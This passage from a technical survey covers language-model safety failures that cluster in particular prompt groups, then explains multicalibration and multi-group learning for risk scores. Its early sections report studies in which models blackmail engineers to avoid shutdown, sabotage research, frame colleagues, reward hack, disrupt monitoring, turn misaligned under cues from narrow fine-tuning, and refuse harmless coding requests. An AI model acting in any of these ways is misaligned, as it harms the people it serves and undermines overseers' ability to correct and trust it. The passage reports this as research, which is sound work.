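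GLM-4-32B did best in conversations, with negative scores on 13 of the 100. The conversations cover ten ways risk can build up over several turns, with ten examples of each. In one of these, the user builds a relationship with the model and then appeals to loyalty or confidentiality. GLM-4-32B got negative scores on six of those ten conversations, nearly half of its failures, but on fewer than 8% of the other 90.

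Six out of ten comes from a small sample and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. But other models had the same weakness. Across all 13, the negative rate was 70% for this kind of pressure, compared with 32% for conversations in which the user first asks for information for protection and later wants to use it to cause harm. The weakest point varies by model. InternLM2.5-20B did worse when a late message referred back to something risky the user had mentioned earlier.

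InternLM2.5-20B was also the best model on single messages, with 14.8% negative scores overall. But on the 15 messages about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person, it had 12 negative scores, or 80%. Every model had between 9 and 14 negative scores on these messages. The pooled rate was 79%, compared with 37% for all single messages. The pooled rate for law and public order was only 19%, so a model that usually recognizes crime may still miss the danger in a teenager's plan to meet a stranger.

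The absolute failure rates are probably too high. A human annotator rescored 150 items and disagreed with the judge on 40, and the judge had been harsher on 38 of those. The differences between groups would remain if the judge was equally harsh on all of them, but the audit was too small to establish that. The models also have no more than 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

### Agentic tasks

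In an agentic task, a model acts through software tools, for instance by reading and sending email. In tests of such tasks with fictional scenarios, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in safety training were largely responsible, because nearly all of that training was chat without tools. It had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it did not carry over to agentic tasks.

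Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over three scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic trained its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on artificial scenarios of this type, and its blackmail rate fell close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used broader methods. Training on a known failing group can fix the measured failure without fixing related ones. The scenarios are contrived, but the evidence is unusually direct because the researchers knew what was in the training data and could change it.

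A second line of work concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that after further training on human feedback, one model's misbehaviour in these experiments depended on the context.

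Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the original experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. One of their most misaligned models, a version of Olmo-7B, had an aggregate misalignment score of 12.8% over six tests. It scored 2.5% and 5.5% on two sets of questions, and 65% on a scenario that gave it a chance to frame a colleague. Without that scenario, its average would be about 2.4%.

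The pattern varied between training runs and between models. A second training run of the same model scored 39% on the same scenario, and two runs of the larger Olmo-32B scored 25% and 15%. In another version of the experiment, GPT-OSS-20B scored 4% on this scenario but 18% on a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring. Some of the Olmo-7B result may not come from reward hacking, because a comparison model that had no chance to cheat also drifted towards misbehaviour. The researchers deliberately left flaws in the training tasks, so the results show how unevenly misbehaviour can spread across tasks but don't measure how often released models misbehave.

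### Politically sensitive topics

A topic can matter even when it is unrelated to the task. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks. The researchers varied only a phrase describing who the code was for, which they put in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). With 121 variants and five attempts at each task per variant, they collected 30,250 responses.

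With no such phrase, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did, a relative increase of 43%. That is 68 of 250 responses, so chance could easily move the figure by five percentage points in either direction. The prompt was also one of 121 variants, and a figure that stands out among so many is likely to be somewhat exaggerated. But CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several phrases that mention Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong religious movement, so the whole effect is less likely to be due to chance.

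The effect was often stronger in a smaller model trained on R1's responses. CrowdStrike lacked the information to determine the cause, but it considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have linked these names with negative behaviour in general.

### Prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data

CrowdStrike's suggestion draws on research into emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves in many other situations. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. For each of three training runs, they then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, 100 times per question.

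The mixed models looked well aligned on the plain questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture. When a system prompt told the models to write their answers inside a code template, the rates for those trained on 20% insecure code rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. If such prompts were rare, either model could still meet an average constraint.

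The cue can be a subject as well as a format. After training on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers at rates that varied by question, such as 4.3% and 8.7%.

The failure rate depends heavily on the remedy. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples, its failure rate with the code template was 0.41%, with most of the remaining failures on two of the eight questions. The original model's rate was zero, and mixing the two kinds of data gave 22.3%. Separate training on good behaviour seems to work much better than dilution, at least in this experiment, though it used much more insecure code than a developer would include by accident.

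Other cues worked on only some models. Dubiński and colleagues also used examples in which the user asks for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of questions with a similar educational framing and to almost none without it. GPT-4o did so for only 0.3% of questions even with the framing.

### Harmless prompts that models refuse

A model can also fail a group of prompts by refusing too much. If the constraint is that the model should answer harmless requests, refusing one is a violation, and these violations can be concentrated in particular groups.

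Rewording a harmless prompt can be enough to make a model refuse it. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, for between 6% and 18% of harmless prompts, the model answered the original but refused at least one rewording. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this share was larger than the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response only after rewording. The comparison is rough because the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics, but it suggests that rewording makes models less consistent in general, not specifically less safe.

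Language has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject, and found that models refused up to about twice as many of the harmless prompts in Korean. Extra refusals therefore explain some of the extra safety in Korean, but not all of it. Among responses that were not refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful content in Korean.

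DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong. It also refused 45% of the coding requests for that group, while Western models almost always wrote the code. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line refusal.

A limit on harmful responses within each group cannot detect wrongful refusals, and may encourage them, because a model can meet the limit by refusing everyone in the group. The adolescent benchmark also fails to detect them. It contains no harmless prompts and gives a mechanical refusal a score of 0, so a model that refused every message would never get a negative score. Each group therefore also needs a limit on wrongful refusals.

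### Which gaps recur?

The evidence is broadest for gaps between languages, which several research groups have found in different models, though the languages in which models do worse vary from model to model. Three separate studies have found that models refuse harmless prompts too often. Two groups, at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, have found models that look much better when answering questions than in some agentic scenarios. After researchers deliberately trained them on bad examples, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed misbehaviour that depended on cues from the training data.

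Each of the other gaps was found in one study. Zhou and colleagues found sensitivity to wording in all five models they tested, and Kempermann and colleagues found the gap for vulnerable users in all three they tested. All 13 models in the adolescent benchmark were weak on offline meetings. But agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks when they are all tested with the same prompts and the same judge. The link between political terms and insecure code has the narrowest support, as it comes from one company's report on DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it.

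## What is multicalibration and how is it achieved?

Multicalibration requires a risk score to be calibrated within every group on a list, not just over all prompts. A simple algorithm can turn almost any score into a multicalibrated one by repeatedly correcting it where it is most wrong. This changes only the estimates of how often the language model fails, so it does not make the model safer.

Multicalibration comes from research on fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with the example of a bank that predicts who will repay a loan. Suppose members of a community repay less often than other people. If the bank scores each of them at the community's average repayment rate, the scores are calibrated for the community, but the bank will turn away members who are very likely to repay. Multicalibration requires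 the scores to be calibrated for those members as a group too, if a simple rule can identify them from the bank's data.

The groups must be identifiable in advance, as with a group constraint. In an example by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on eight of them. The two dry days are not a fault in the forecast, because nothing distinguished them from the other eight beforehand.

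### The definition

Let s be the risk score of a response, and let y be 1 if the response is a violation and 0 if it is not. Roth, in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook, defines the calibration error within a group g as

K(g) = Σᵥ Pr(s = v given g = 1) · (v − Pr(y = 1 given s = v and g = 1))²

The sum runs over every value v that the score takes. The term in the large brackets is the gap between the score v and the actual violation rate among the group's responses with that score. The factor in front of it is the share of the group's responses that have that score, so K(g) is the average squared gap within the group. The score is multicalibrated on a list of groups G, up to a tolerance α, if

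K(g) ≤ α / μ(g), for every g in G

The limit is looser for smaller groups. Multiplying both sides by μ(g) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to work with. A cell is the set of responses in group g with score v, and w is the cell's share of all responses. For each group, the sum of w · gap² over its cells must be at most α.

For example, the list might have three groups: everyone, medical prompts and non-English prompts. The last two overlap, so there are four kinds of prompt.

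| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| English, not medical | 60% | 1% |
| English, medical | 10% | 5% |
| Non-English, not medical | 20% | 5% |
| Non-English, medical | 10% | 28% |

The overall violation rate is 0.6 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 2.8 = 4.9%, so a score of 4.9% for every response is calibrated overall. But the violation rate is 16.5% for medical prompts, which make up 20% of the total, and 12.7% for non-English prompts. The gap for medical prompts is 11.6 percentage points, which gives K = 0.116² ≈ 0.0135. With α = 0.0005, the limit for this group is 0.0005 / 0.2 = 0.0025. K is more than five times this limit, so the score is not multicalibrated.

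The original definition, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, instead uses the same tolerance for every group and considers only groups above a minimum size. Within each group, the average true probability at each score must be within α of that score, except for up to a fraction α of the group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses Roth's version for scores that estimate whether a language model's response is, for example, false or unsafe.

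### Multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition. It requires only that the mean score in each group be close to the group's violation rate:

(E[s given g = 1] − Pr(y = 1 given g = 1))² ≤ α / μ(g), for every g in G

Every multicalibrated score is also multiaccurate with the same tolerance, because the square of an average gap is never larger than the average of the squared gaps. But a multiaccurate score may not be multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which every member has a true probability of 50%, while the predictor gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The group's mean score is correct even though each member's score is off by 0.5.

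A multiaccurate score is easy to compute. Roth shows that it is enough to add a fixed amount to the original score for each group that a response belongs to, and to choose the amounts that minimize the mean squared error, E[(s − y)²]. In the example, this gives a score of 12.1% to English medical prompts, 8.6% to non-English prompts that are not medical, and 20.9% to non-English medical prompts. (The remaining prompts get −0.2%, which is impossible for a probability, because nothing in the method keeps the sums between 0 and 1.)

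The mean score is now exactly right for all three groups on the list. But the score is 7.1 points too high for English medical prompts and 7.1 points too low for non-English ones, and these errors cancel in the mean for medical prompts. Adding a fixed amount per group can't capture how much riskier non-English medical prompts are than the two groups separately would suggest. Multiaccuracy would be enough for a developer who only wants to report each group's violation rate, but not for one who wants to block every response with a risk above 25%, because the responses that fail 28% of the time would get through.

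A predictor can be more accurate overall and still have larger errors within groups. A predictor that gave the true probability for every prompt would be multicalibrated on any list of groups, but real predictors are not that accurate. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) compared a linear model with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on simulated data. The random forest often had the lower squared error overall, but its mean prediction could be further from the mean outcome for particular groups. One reason is that a linear model fitted by least squares automatically matches the mean outcome in its training data for each group whose label is among its inputs. When Ye and Li left out the group labels, the linear model's errors within groups grew.

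### The correction algorithm

The algorithm can start from any score. For now, assume that it has access to the true violation rates. Roth's version repeats three steps:

1. For every group and every score level, compute w · (v − u)², where w is the mass of the cell, v is its current score and u is its true violation rate.
2. Find the cell with the largest value, and replace its score v with u.
3. Check whether every group is now within the tolerance. If not, go back to the first step.

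The original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts with a score of one half for everyone. It goes through the groups and corrects any sufficiently large cell whose score is too far off, without first searching for the worst one.

In the example, every response starts with a score of 4.9%, so each group is a single cell. The value is 0 for everyone, 0.2 × 0.116² ≈ 0.0027 for medical prompts and 0.3 × 0.078² ≈ 0.0018 for non-English prompts. The first correction therefore raises the score for all medical prompts to 16.5%. The table shows the scores after each round, with α = 0.0005.

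| Kind of prompt | True rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, not medical | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 2% |
| English, medical | 5% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Non-English, not medical | 5% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 2% |
| Non-English, medical | 28% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

After the first round, all medical prompts have a score of 16.5%, which is right for them as a whole. But the non-English prompts with that score are exactly the non-English medical prompts, which fail 28% of the time. Their value is 0.1 × 0.115² ≈ 0.0013, the largest of any cell, so the second round raises their score to 28%. Only English medical prompts still have a score of 16.5%, and they fail 5% of the time, so the third round lowers their score to 5%.

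The remaining 80% of prompts, which are not medical, still have a score of 4.9%. Their average violation rate is 2%, which gives 0.8 × 0.029² ≈ 0.0007. This is above the threshold, so the fourth round lowers their score to 2%.

The algorithm found the high risk of non-English medical prompts even though this combination was not on the list. This happened because the first correction gave medical prompts their own score, which separated them from the other non-English prompts. Such a result isn't guaranteed, because multicalibration on two groups does not in general imply calibration on their overlap. A developer who cares about a combination should therefore add it to the list.

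### Why the process stops

The process eventually ends, even though correcting the scores for one group could make them worse for another. The proof uses the mean squared error over all responses, which falls with every correction.

Consider the cell that the algorithm corrects, with mass w, old score v and true rate u. The mean of y in this cell is u, so the drop in squared error within the cell is

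E[(v − y)² − (u − y)²] = v² − u² − 2(v − u)u = (v − u)²

No other scores change, so the overall error falls by w · (v − u)², the same value the algorithm used to choose the cell.

While some group is outside the tolerance, its values of w · (v − u)² add up to more than α. If the score takes at most m different values, the group has at most m cells, so at least one cell has w · (v − u)² above α/m. The algorithm picks the cell where this quantity is largest across all groups, so each round lowers the mean squared error by more than α/m. The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so the algorithm needs fewer than m/α rounds.

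In the example, the four corrections lower the error from 0.0466 to 0.0406, in turn by about 0.0027, 0.0013, 0.0013 and 0.0007. Even a score equal to the true rate for each of the four kinds of prompt would have an error of 0.0403, because whether a particular response is a violation is partly chance.

However, a correction can create a new score level and so increase m, which shrinks the progress guaranteed in each later round. The process still stops, but the bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/α. Roth solves this by rounding every score to the nearest multiple of α, which leaves at most 1/α + 1 levels. Rounding undoes a little of the progress, but each round still lowers the error by at least α²/4, so the algorithm stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds.

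That is a worst case, and typically very pessimistic. With α = 0.0005 it allows 16 million rounds, while the example took four. (The scores in the example are all multiples of 0.0005, so rounding would not change them.)

The proof also implies that achieving multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, at least when the true rates are known. No correction raises the mean squared error, and the initial rounding raises it by at most slightly more than α. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues contrast this with many other definitions of fairness, which can make a predictor less accurate.

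### What the tolerance permits

At the end of the example, non-English prompts that are not medical have a score of 2% but fail 5% of the time. They make up 20% of all prompts, so their value is 0.2 × 0.03² = 0.00018, below the threshold of 0.0005. All three groups are within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops.

Before the last round, the score for these prompts was 4.9%, almost exactly right. The fourth correction made it worse because it also covered non-medical English prompts, whose score of 4.9% was nearly five times too high. There are three times as many of those English prompts, so the overall error fell. The proof guarantees that each round improves the score over all prompts taken together, but not for every group. Setting α to 0.0001 would lead to a fifth round, which would raise the score for these non-English prompts to 5%.

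A cell with mass w can have an error of up to √(α/w). With a tolerance of α = 0.0005, a cell with 20% of all responses can be off by 5 percentage points, and one with 10% can be off by 7. For a cell with 0.05% of responses, which is the share of ChatGPT messages that show signs of suicidal thinking, the formula gives 100 points, so the error is effectively unlimited. An average constraint has the same weakness for small groups. Limiting that cell's error to 10 points would require α to be a hundred times smaller, which would make the worst-case number of rounds 10,000 times larger.

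Some errors remain no matter how small the tolerance is, because they cancel within a cell. Fedorova and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common cases whose true rates are 100%, 0% and 0%. The first and third have a score of 20% and belong to the same group, so the algorithm uses only their average rate of 50%. With α = 0.2, the gap between this rate and the score is small enough to ignore. When they add a group that contains only the first case, the algorithm corrects its score to 100%. In another of their examples, one case belongs to no group, so the algorithm cannot correct its score. Including "everyone" as a group avoids this second problem.

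Fedorova and colleagues show that adding groups to the list can lower the score's final squared error only if the new groups carry information about the score's errors that the existing groups don't provide.

### Working from a sample

In practice nobody knows the true violation rates, so the algorithm uses the rates in a sample of n responses that a judge has labelled. Some of the gaps it corrects will then be due to chance. For example, if a cell contains 20 labelled responses and its true rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 is a violation. Correcting the cell would then set its score to zero.

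The tolerance gives some protection against this. A cell with mass w contains about wn labelled responses, so chance alone produces an average squared gap of u(1 − u)/(wn). Multiplying by w gives u(1 − u)/n, which does not depend on the cell's size. For a violation rate of 5% and 10,000 labelled responses, this is about 0.000005, a hundredth of the threshold in the example. With only 100 labelled responses, it is about 0.0005, so the algorithm would often be correcting noise. Roth set the limit on K(g) at α/μ(g) for the same reason, so that the permitted error grows, as groups get smaller, at the same rate as the unavoidable error in estimating their violation rates.

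A long list of groups makes overfitting more likely. The algorithm always picks the largest gap, and the largest of several thousand gaps is probably at least partly due to chance.

Reusing the same sample in every round of multicalibration also means that the usual statistical guarantees no longer apply directly, because they assume that the choice of what to measure did not depend on the data. The cells to check depend on the current scores, which the algorithm has already corrected using the same data. This differs from multiaccuracy, where the sets to check are the groups themselves, which the developer fixes in advance.

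Drawing a new sample for every round would solve this but would require far more labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit what the algorithm can learn from the sample. The algorithm submits its current score for a cell and gets a new value back only if the score is clearly wrong. Otherwise it gets only confirmation that the score is close enough. They implement this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any single record can influence a result.

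Roth's argument is simpler. The algorithm rounds its scores and stops after a limited number of rounds, so it can produce only a finite number of predictors from a given starting score. A large enough sample will give accurate estimates for all of them at once, including the one the algorithm outputs. Roth says in the talk *Calibration in the Age of AI* that the best possible sample size is now known.

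A common safeguard is to stop the algorithm early. Ye and Li's version uses one part of the data to propose corrections and another to choose among them and decide when to stop. Their simulations suggest that continuing to make corrections can eventually make predictions less accurate overall, and that stopping early limits this loss. The proof that every correction lowers the error assumes that the algorithm knows the true rates, so it is consistent with these results.

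### MCGrad: multicalibration without a list of groups

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why companies rarely used multicalibration: the correction algorithm needs a list of groups, it gets slower as the list grows, and it could make a working model worse. The team developed MCGrad at Meta, where they found that many engineers struggled to say which groups mattered.

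MCGrad needs only features, such as a user's age and country, not a list of groups such as "adults in the US". It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The existing score is an extra feature, so a tree can split the responses by country, age and score into cells much like those in the correction algorithm. Fitting the trees amounts to searching for cells where the score is wrong and correcting it there.

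Changing the scores also changes the cells, so MCGrad repeats the procedure with the new scores as the extra feature. It holds back part of the data and stops when another round would increase the log loss on that part. Log loss measures prediction error and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If even the first round doesn't help, MCGrad returns the original scores.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, with tasks such as predicting income from census data or whether a borrower will default. They measured multicalibration error as the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. The table shows the average reduction in this error compared with a simple starting model. The first column covers many groups that the researchers generated by combining features, and the second covers fewer than 15 groups per dataset.

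| Method | Generated groups | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| DFMC, a 2025 method that uses boosted trees and a list of groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression, which recalibrates scores without using groups | 9.6% | 16% |
| The algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad did much better on generated groups partly because DFMC and the original algorithm work from the short list. On that list, DFMC did almost as well as MCGrad, although MCGrad was not given the list. MCGrad never worsened the starting model, while the original algorithm increased the error for generated groups on four datasets. MCGrad is also much faster with long lists. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 1,300 for DFMC and 5,000 for the original algorithm.

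On six of the 11 datasets, MCGrad's multicalibration error was more than twice as high when it stopped after one round as when it ran for repeated rounds. On four of the census datasets, it ran for between 20 and 35 rounds.

Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests on one platform, Tax and colleagues compared it with Platt scaling, which fits a single correction curve for all cases. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of 27 models, and Meta switched those 24 to it. On a second platform, adding MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and overall calibration error for 86% of them. In a later round of tests with 65 models, log loss improved for 80.3% and overall calibration error for 86%.

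The median improvement in log loss was small, at 1.4% in the first round and 0.9% in the second, but overall calibration error fell by more than half in the median case. Some models got worse, and in the second round calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

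These results show that MCGrad works at scale and usually improves predictions. They are weaker evidence that it corrects scores within groups, because the production figures measure accuracy and calibration over all cases, not multicalibration error. The evidence for correction within groups comes from the public datasets.

Tax and colleagues did not test MCGrad on text, but they suggest it could work with embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers. A developer could also supply features such as the language and topic of a prompt. Small groups would still be difficult with either approach. To avoid overfitting, MCGrad's default settings prevent a tree from isolating a set of cases unless the sum of s(1 − s) over the set is at least 20, where s is each case's risk score. For responses with a risk score of about 1%, that takes roughly 2,000 labelled examples. If a group makes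 up 0.05% of prompts, a random sample would need about 4 million prompts to include that many from the group.

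## Which guarantees can hold for every group at once?

A developer who lists groups of prompts can promise several things about all of them. The table orders four such promises from least to most demanding. An accurate risk score is the least demanding because even a very unsafe language model can have one.

| Promise | Formula | When a developer can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk score is accurate in every group. | K(g) ≤ α/μ(g) for every g in G | Always, with enough labelled data |
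| The model does about as well in every group as the best available model for that group. | L(f, g) ≤ min L(h, g) + ε for every g in G | Whenever the loss adds up over prompts |
| The violation rate is within the limit in every group. | r(g) ≤ ε for every g in G | Only if some permitted behavior achieves it |
| Every single prompt is within the limit. | p(x) ≤ ε for every x | Not from finite data alone, unless the model refuses everything |

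### Accurate scores and the data they need

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that the true probabilities are multicalibrated on any list of groups. The calibration requirements for different groups therefore never conflict, and the remaining question is how much data it takes to find a good score.

Research on this question measures error slightly differently from Roth's definition. For each group, it adds up the gaps between the score and the violation rate in each cell, weighting each gap by the cell's share of all responses. The multicalibration error is the largest of these sums, and ε is the limit on it. The average gap within a group can therefore be as large as ε/μ(g). With ε = 0.01, that is 1 percentage point over all prompts, 5 points in a group with 20% of prompts and 50 points in a group with 2%.

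*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about ε⁻³ labelled responses in the worst case, while calibration over all prompts takes about ε⁻². For ε = 0.01, that is a million labelled responses instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Calibration over all prompts needs fewer because it can be achieved by giving every response the same score, the overall violation rate, and estimating one rate to within ε takes about ε⁻² labelled responses.

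The proof constructs a case in which this shortcut fails. It uses m equally common kinds of prompt, with m close to 1/ε, whose true violation rates rise in uneven steps. Any score that is multicalibrated on a certain, fairly short list of groups must be close to the true rates. Estimating one rate to within 1/m takes about m² responses, so estimating all m rates takes about m³. With ε = 0.01, that is about 100 kinds of prompt with 10,000 responses each.

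The number of samples needed grows as ε⁻² again if the list of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks. A list of |G| groups divides prompts into at most 2^|G| combinations of memberships, and the developer can estimate a violation rate for each combination with about 2^|G|·ε⁻² samples in total. Six overlapping groups form up to 64 combinations, which require up to about 640,000 samples for ε = 0.01. Seven groups could require 1.28 million, more than the general figure, so this method suits only short lists or groups that overlap little. Twenty languages that don't overlap form only 20 combinations and need about 200,000 samples.

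A long list of groups requires only slightly more samples than a short one. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, give the current rate for the number of samples needed as log|G|/ε² + 1/ε³. With ε = 0.01, going from a few groups to a million adds only about 140,000 samples to the original million. They also study a weaker guarantee, that the score is calibrated over all prompts and has the right mean in every group. This takes about ε⁻⁵ᐟ² samples, or 100,000 in the example, but only if the score may be partly random. A score that always gives the same response the same value needs at least ε⁻⁸ᐟ³, or about 215,000.

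A random score can be calibrated and still be of little use. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of all cases are always negative and the other half always positive. A negative case has a two-thirds chance of scoring 1/3 and otherwise scores 2/3, while a positive case has a two-thirds chance of scoring 2/3 and otherwise scores 1/3. A third of the cases that score 1/3 are then positive, as are two thirds of those that score 2/3, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But if each half is always given the same one of these two scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6. A filter based on such a random score could block a response one day and release the same response the next, which also makes the filter harder to audit. The paper proves that full multicalibration doesn't require randomness, because a fixed score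 can achieve it with about ε⁻³ samples.

Some collections of groups are too large to list, such as all groups that a small decision tree can define. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) measures their size by the VC dimension d, the largest number of prompts that the groups can split in every possible way. With unlimited computing power, about ε⁻³ + d·ε⁻² samples are enough. Algorithms that can search the collection only through a limited number of calls to a standard optimization routine need about d·ε⁻³ samples when d is at least about 1/ε. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about a billion samples instead of 11 million.

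These figures are worst-case bounds, and real prompts may need far fewer samples. The bounds also fell quickly as the theory improved. By the same measure of error, the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had a bound of about ε⁻⁷ samples, or 100 trillion for ε = 0.01.

### Which measures of risk can be multicalibrated

When each response either is or isn't a violation, the score estimates a mean. If responses are graded by severity, a developer might instead want to score the worst outcomes, for example by the mean severity of the worst 10% of responses. Unlike a mean, this measure, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), can't be multicalibrated on its own.

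Suppose groups A and B are equally large. Every response in A has a loss of 5, while in B 95% of responses have a loss of 0 and 5% have a loss of 10. The worst 10% of responses have a mean loss of 5 in each group, so the correct CVaR score is 5 for both. But the worst 10% of all responses consist of 2.5% with a loss of 10 and 7.5% with a loss of 5, which gives a mean of 6.25, so a score of 5 is wrong for the two groups together. If the list of groups includes A, B and "everyone", no score for CVaR alone can be right for all three.

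A mean doesn't have this problem, because combining two groups with the same mean leaves the mean unchanged. *Fair Risk Control* (Zhang, Roth and Zhang, 2024) summarizes the general rule that a measure can be multicalibrated if and only if it minimizes some average prediction error. The mean minimizes squared error, and the median minimizes absolute error. Other quantiles, such as the loss that 90% of responses stay below, minimize a version of absolute error that weights overestimates and underestimates differently.

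The remedy for CVaR is to predict a quantile along with it. The 90% quantile is 5 in group A and 0 in group B, so the pair (quantile, CVaR) is (5, 5) for A and (0, 5) for B. Because the pairs differ, calibration no longer pools the two groups. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, prove that multicalibrating such pairs takes about ε⁻⁴ samples, or 100 million for ε = 0.01. Adding a third measure that depends on the first two raises this to ε⁻⁵. They also show that variance has the same problem as CVaR, and that predicting the mean along with variance solves it.

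### Doing as well as the best model for each group

A stronger promise concerns the model's own performance. Suppose a developer has a set H of candidate models, and let L(h, g) be the average loss of candidate h on group g, where the loss might be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Multi-group learning, which Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, introduced for classifiers, looks for a single model f that satisfies

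L(f, g) ≤ min L(h, g) + ε, for every g in G

The minimum is over the candidates, so the best candidate can differ from group to group. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can send each group's prompts to its best candidate. This is harder when groups overlap, because one candidate may be best for Portuguese prompts and another for medical ones, and a Portuguese medical prompt can go to only one of them. The solution is therefore usually a combination of candidates rather than a member of H, as *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) and *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) both note.

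If a group's loss is the average of the losses on its prompts, some rule always satisfies the guarantee for every group at once. One such rule sends each prompt to the candidate with the lowest expected loss on that prompt. No candidate has a lower expected loss than this rule on any prompt, so none has a lower average loss over any group. Nobody can find this rule from limited data, but the guarantee requires only that f's loss come close to that of the best single candidate within each listed group.

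Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, show how close. If a group has n(g) labelled examples, f can come within about

√(log(|H|·|G|) / n(g))

of the best candidate. With 10 candidates, 1,000 groups and 10,000 labelled prompts from a group, this is about 3 percentage points, ignoring constants. With 1,000 labelled prompts it is about 10 points. If the developer cared about only that one group, the figure for 1,000 prompts would be about 5 points, so covering the other 999 groups roughly doubles the error.

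The method that achieves this is complicated and partly random. Tosh and Hsu also give a simpler one, which produces an ordered list of rules such as "if the prompt is medical, use model B; otherwise, if it is in Portuguese, use model A". Whenever some candidate clearly beats the current list on some group, the algorithm puts a new rule for that group at the front. Each new rule lowers the overall loss, so the algorithm eventually stops. However, its guarantee is much weaker. If the smallest group has 1% of the data, the bound for a group with 10,000 examples is about 45 points instead of 3. The list may do better than its bound in practice.

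The promise can be impossible to keep when the loss is not a sum of losses on individual prompts. Rothblum and Yona cite an example by Blum and Lykouris in which the loss is the average of two error rates. For a language model, these could be the share of harmful requests that it answers and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 requests in group A are harmful. Answering one of them raises the first rate by 1 point, while refusing a harmless one raises the second by only 0.11 points. If 900 of the 1,000 requests in group B are harmful, the figures are reversed. Suppose also that some requests belong to both groups and are equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Refusing them is better for A, but answering them is better for B, so no model can be close to the best for both.

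In groups A and B, the best way to treat a prompt depends on the other prompts in the group. Under mild assumptions, Rothblum and Yona prove that multi-group learning is possible for exactly those losses where the best treatment depends only on the prompt itself. Calibration error is one of these losses, even though it isn't a simple average over prompts.

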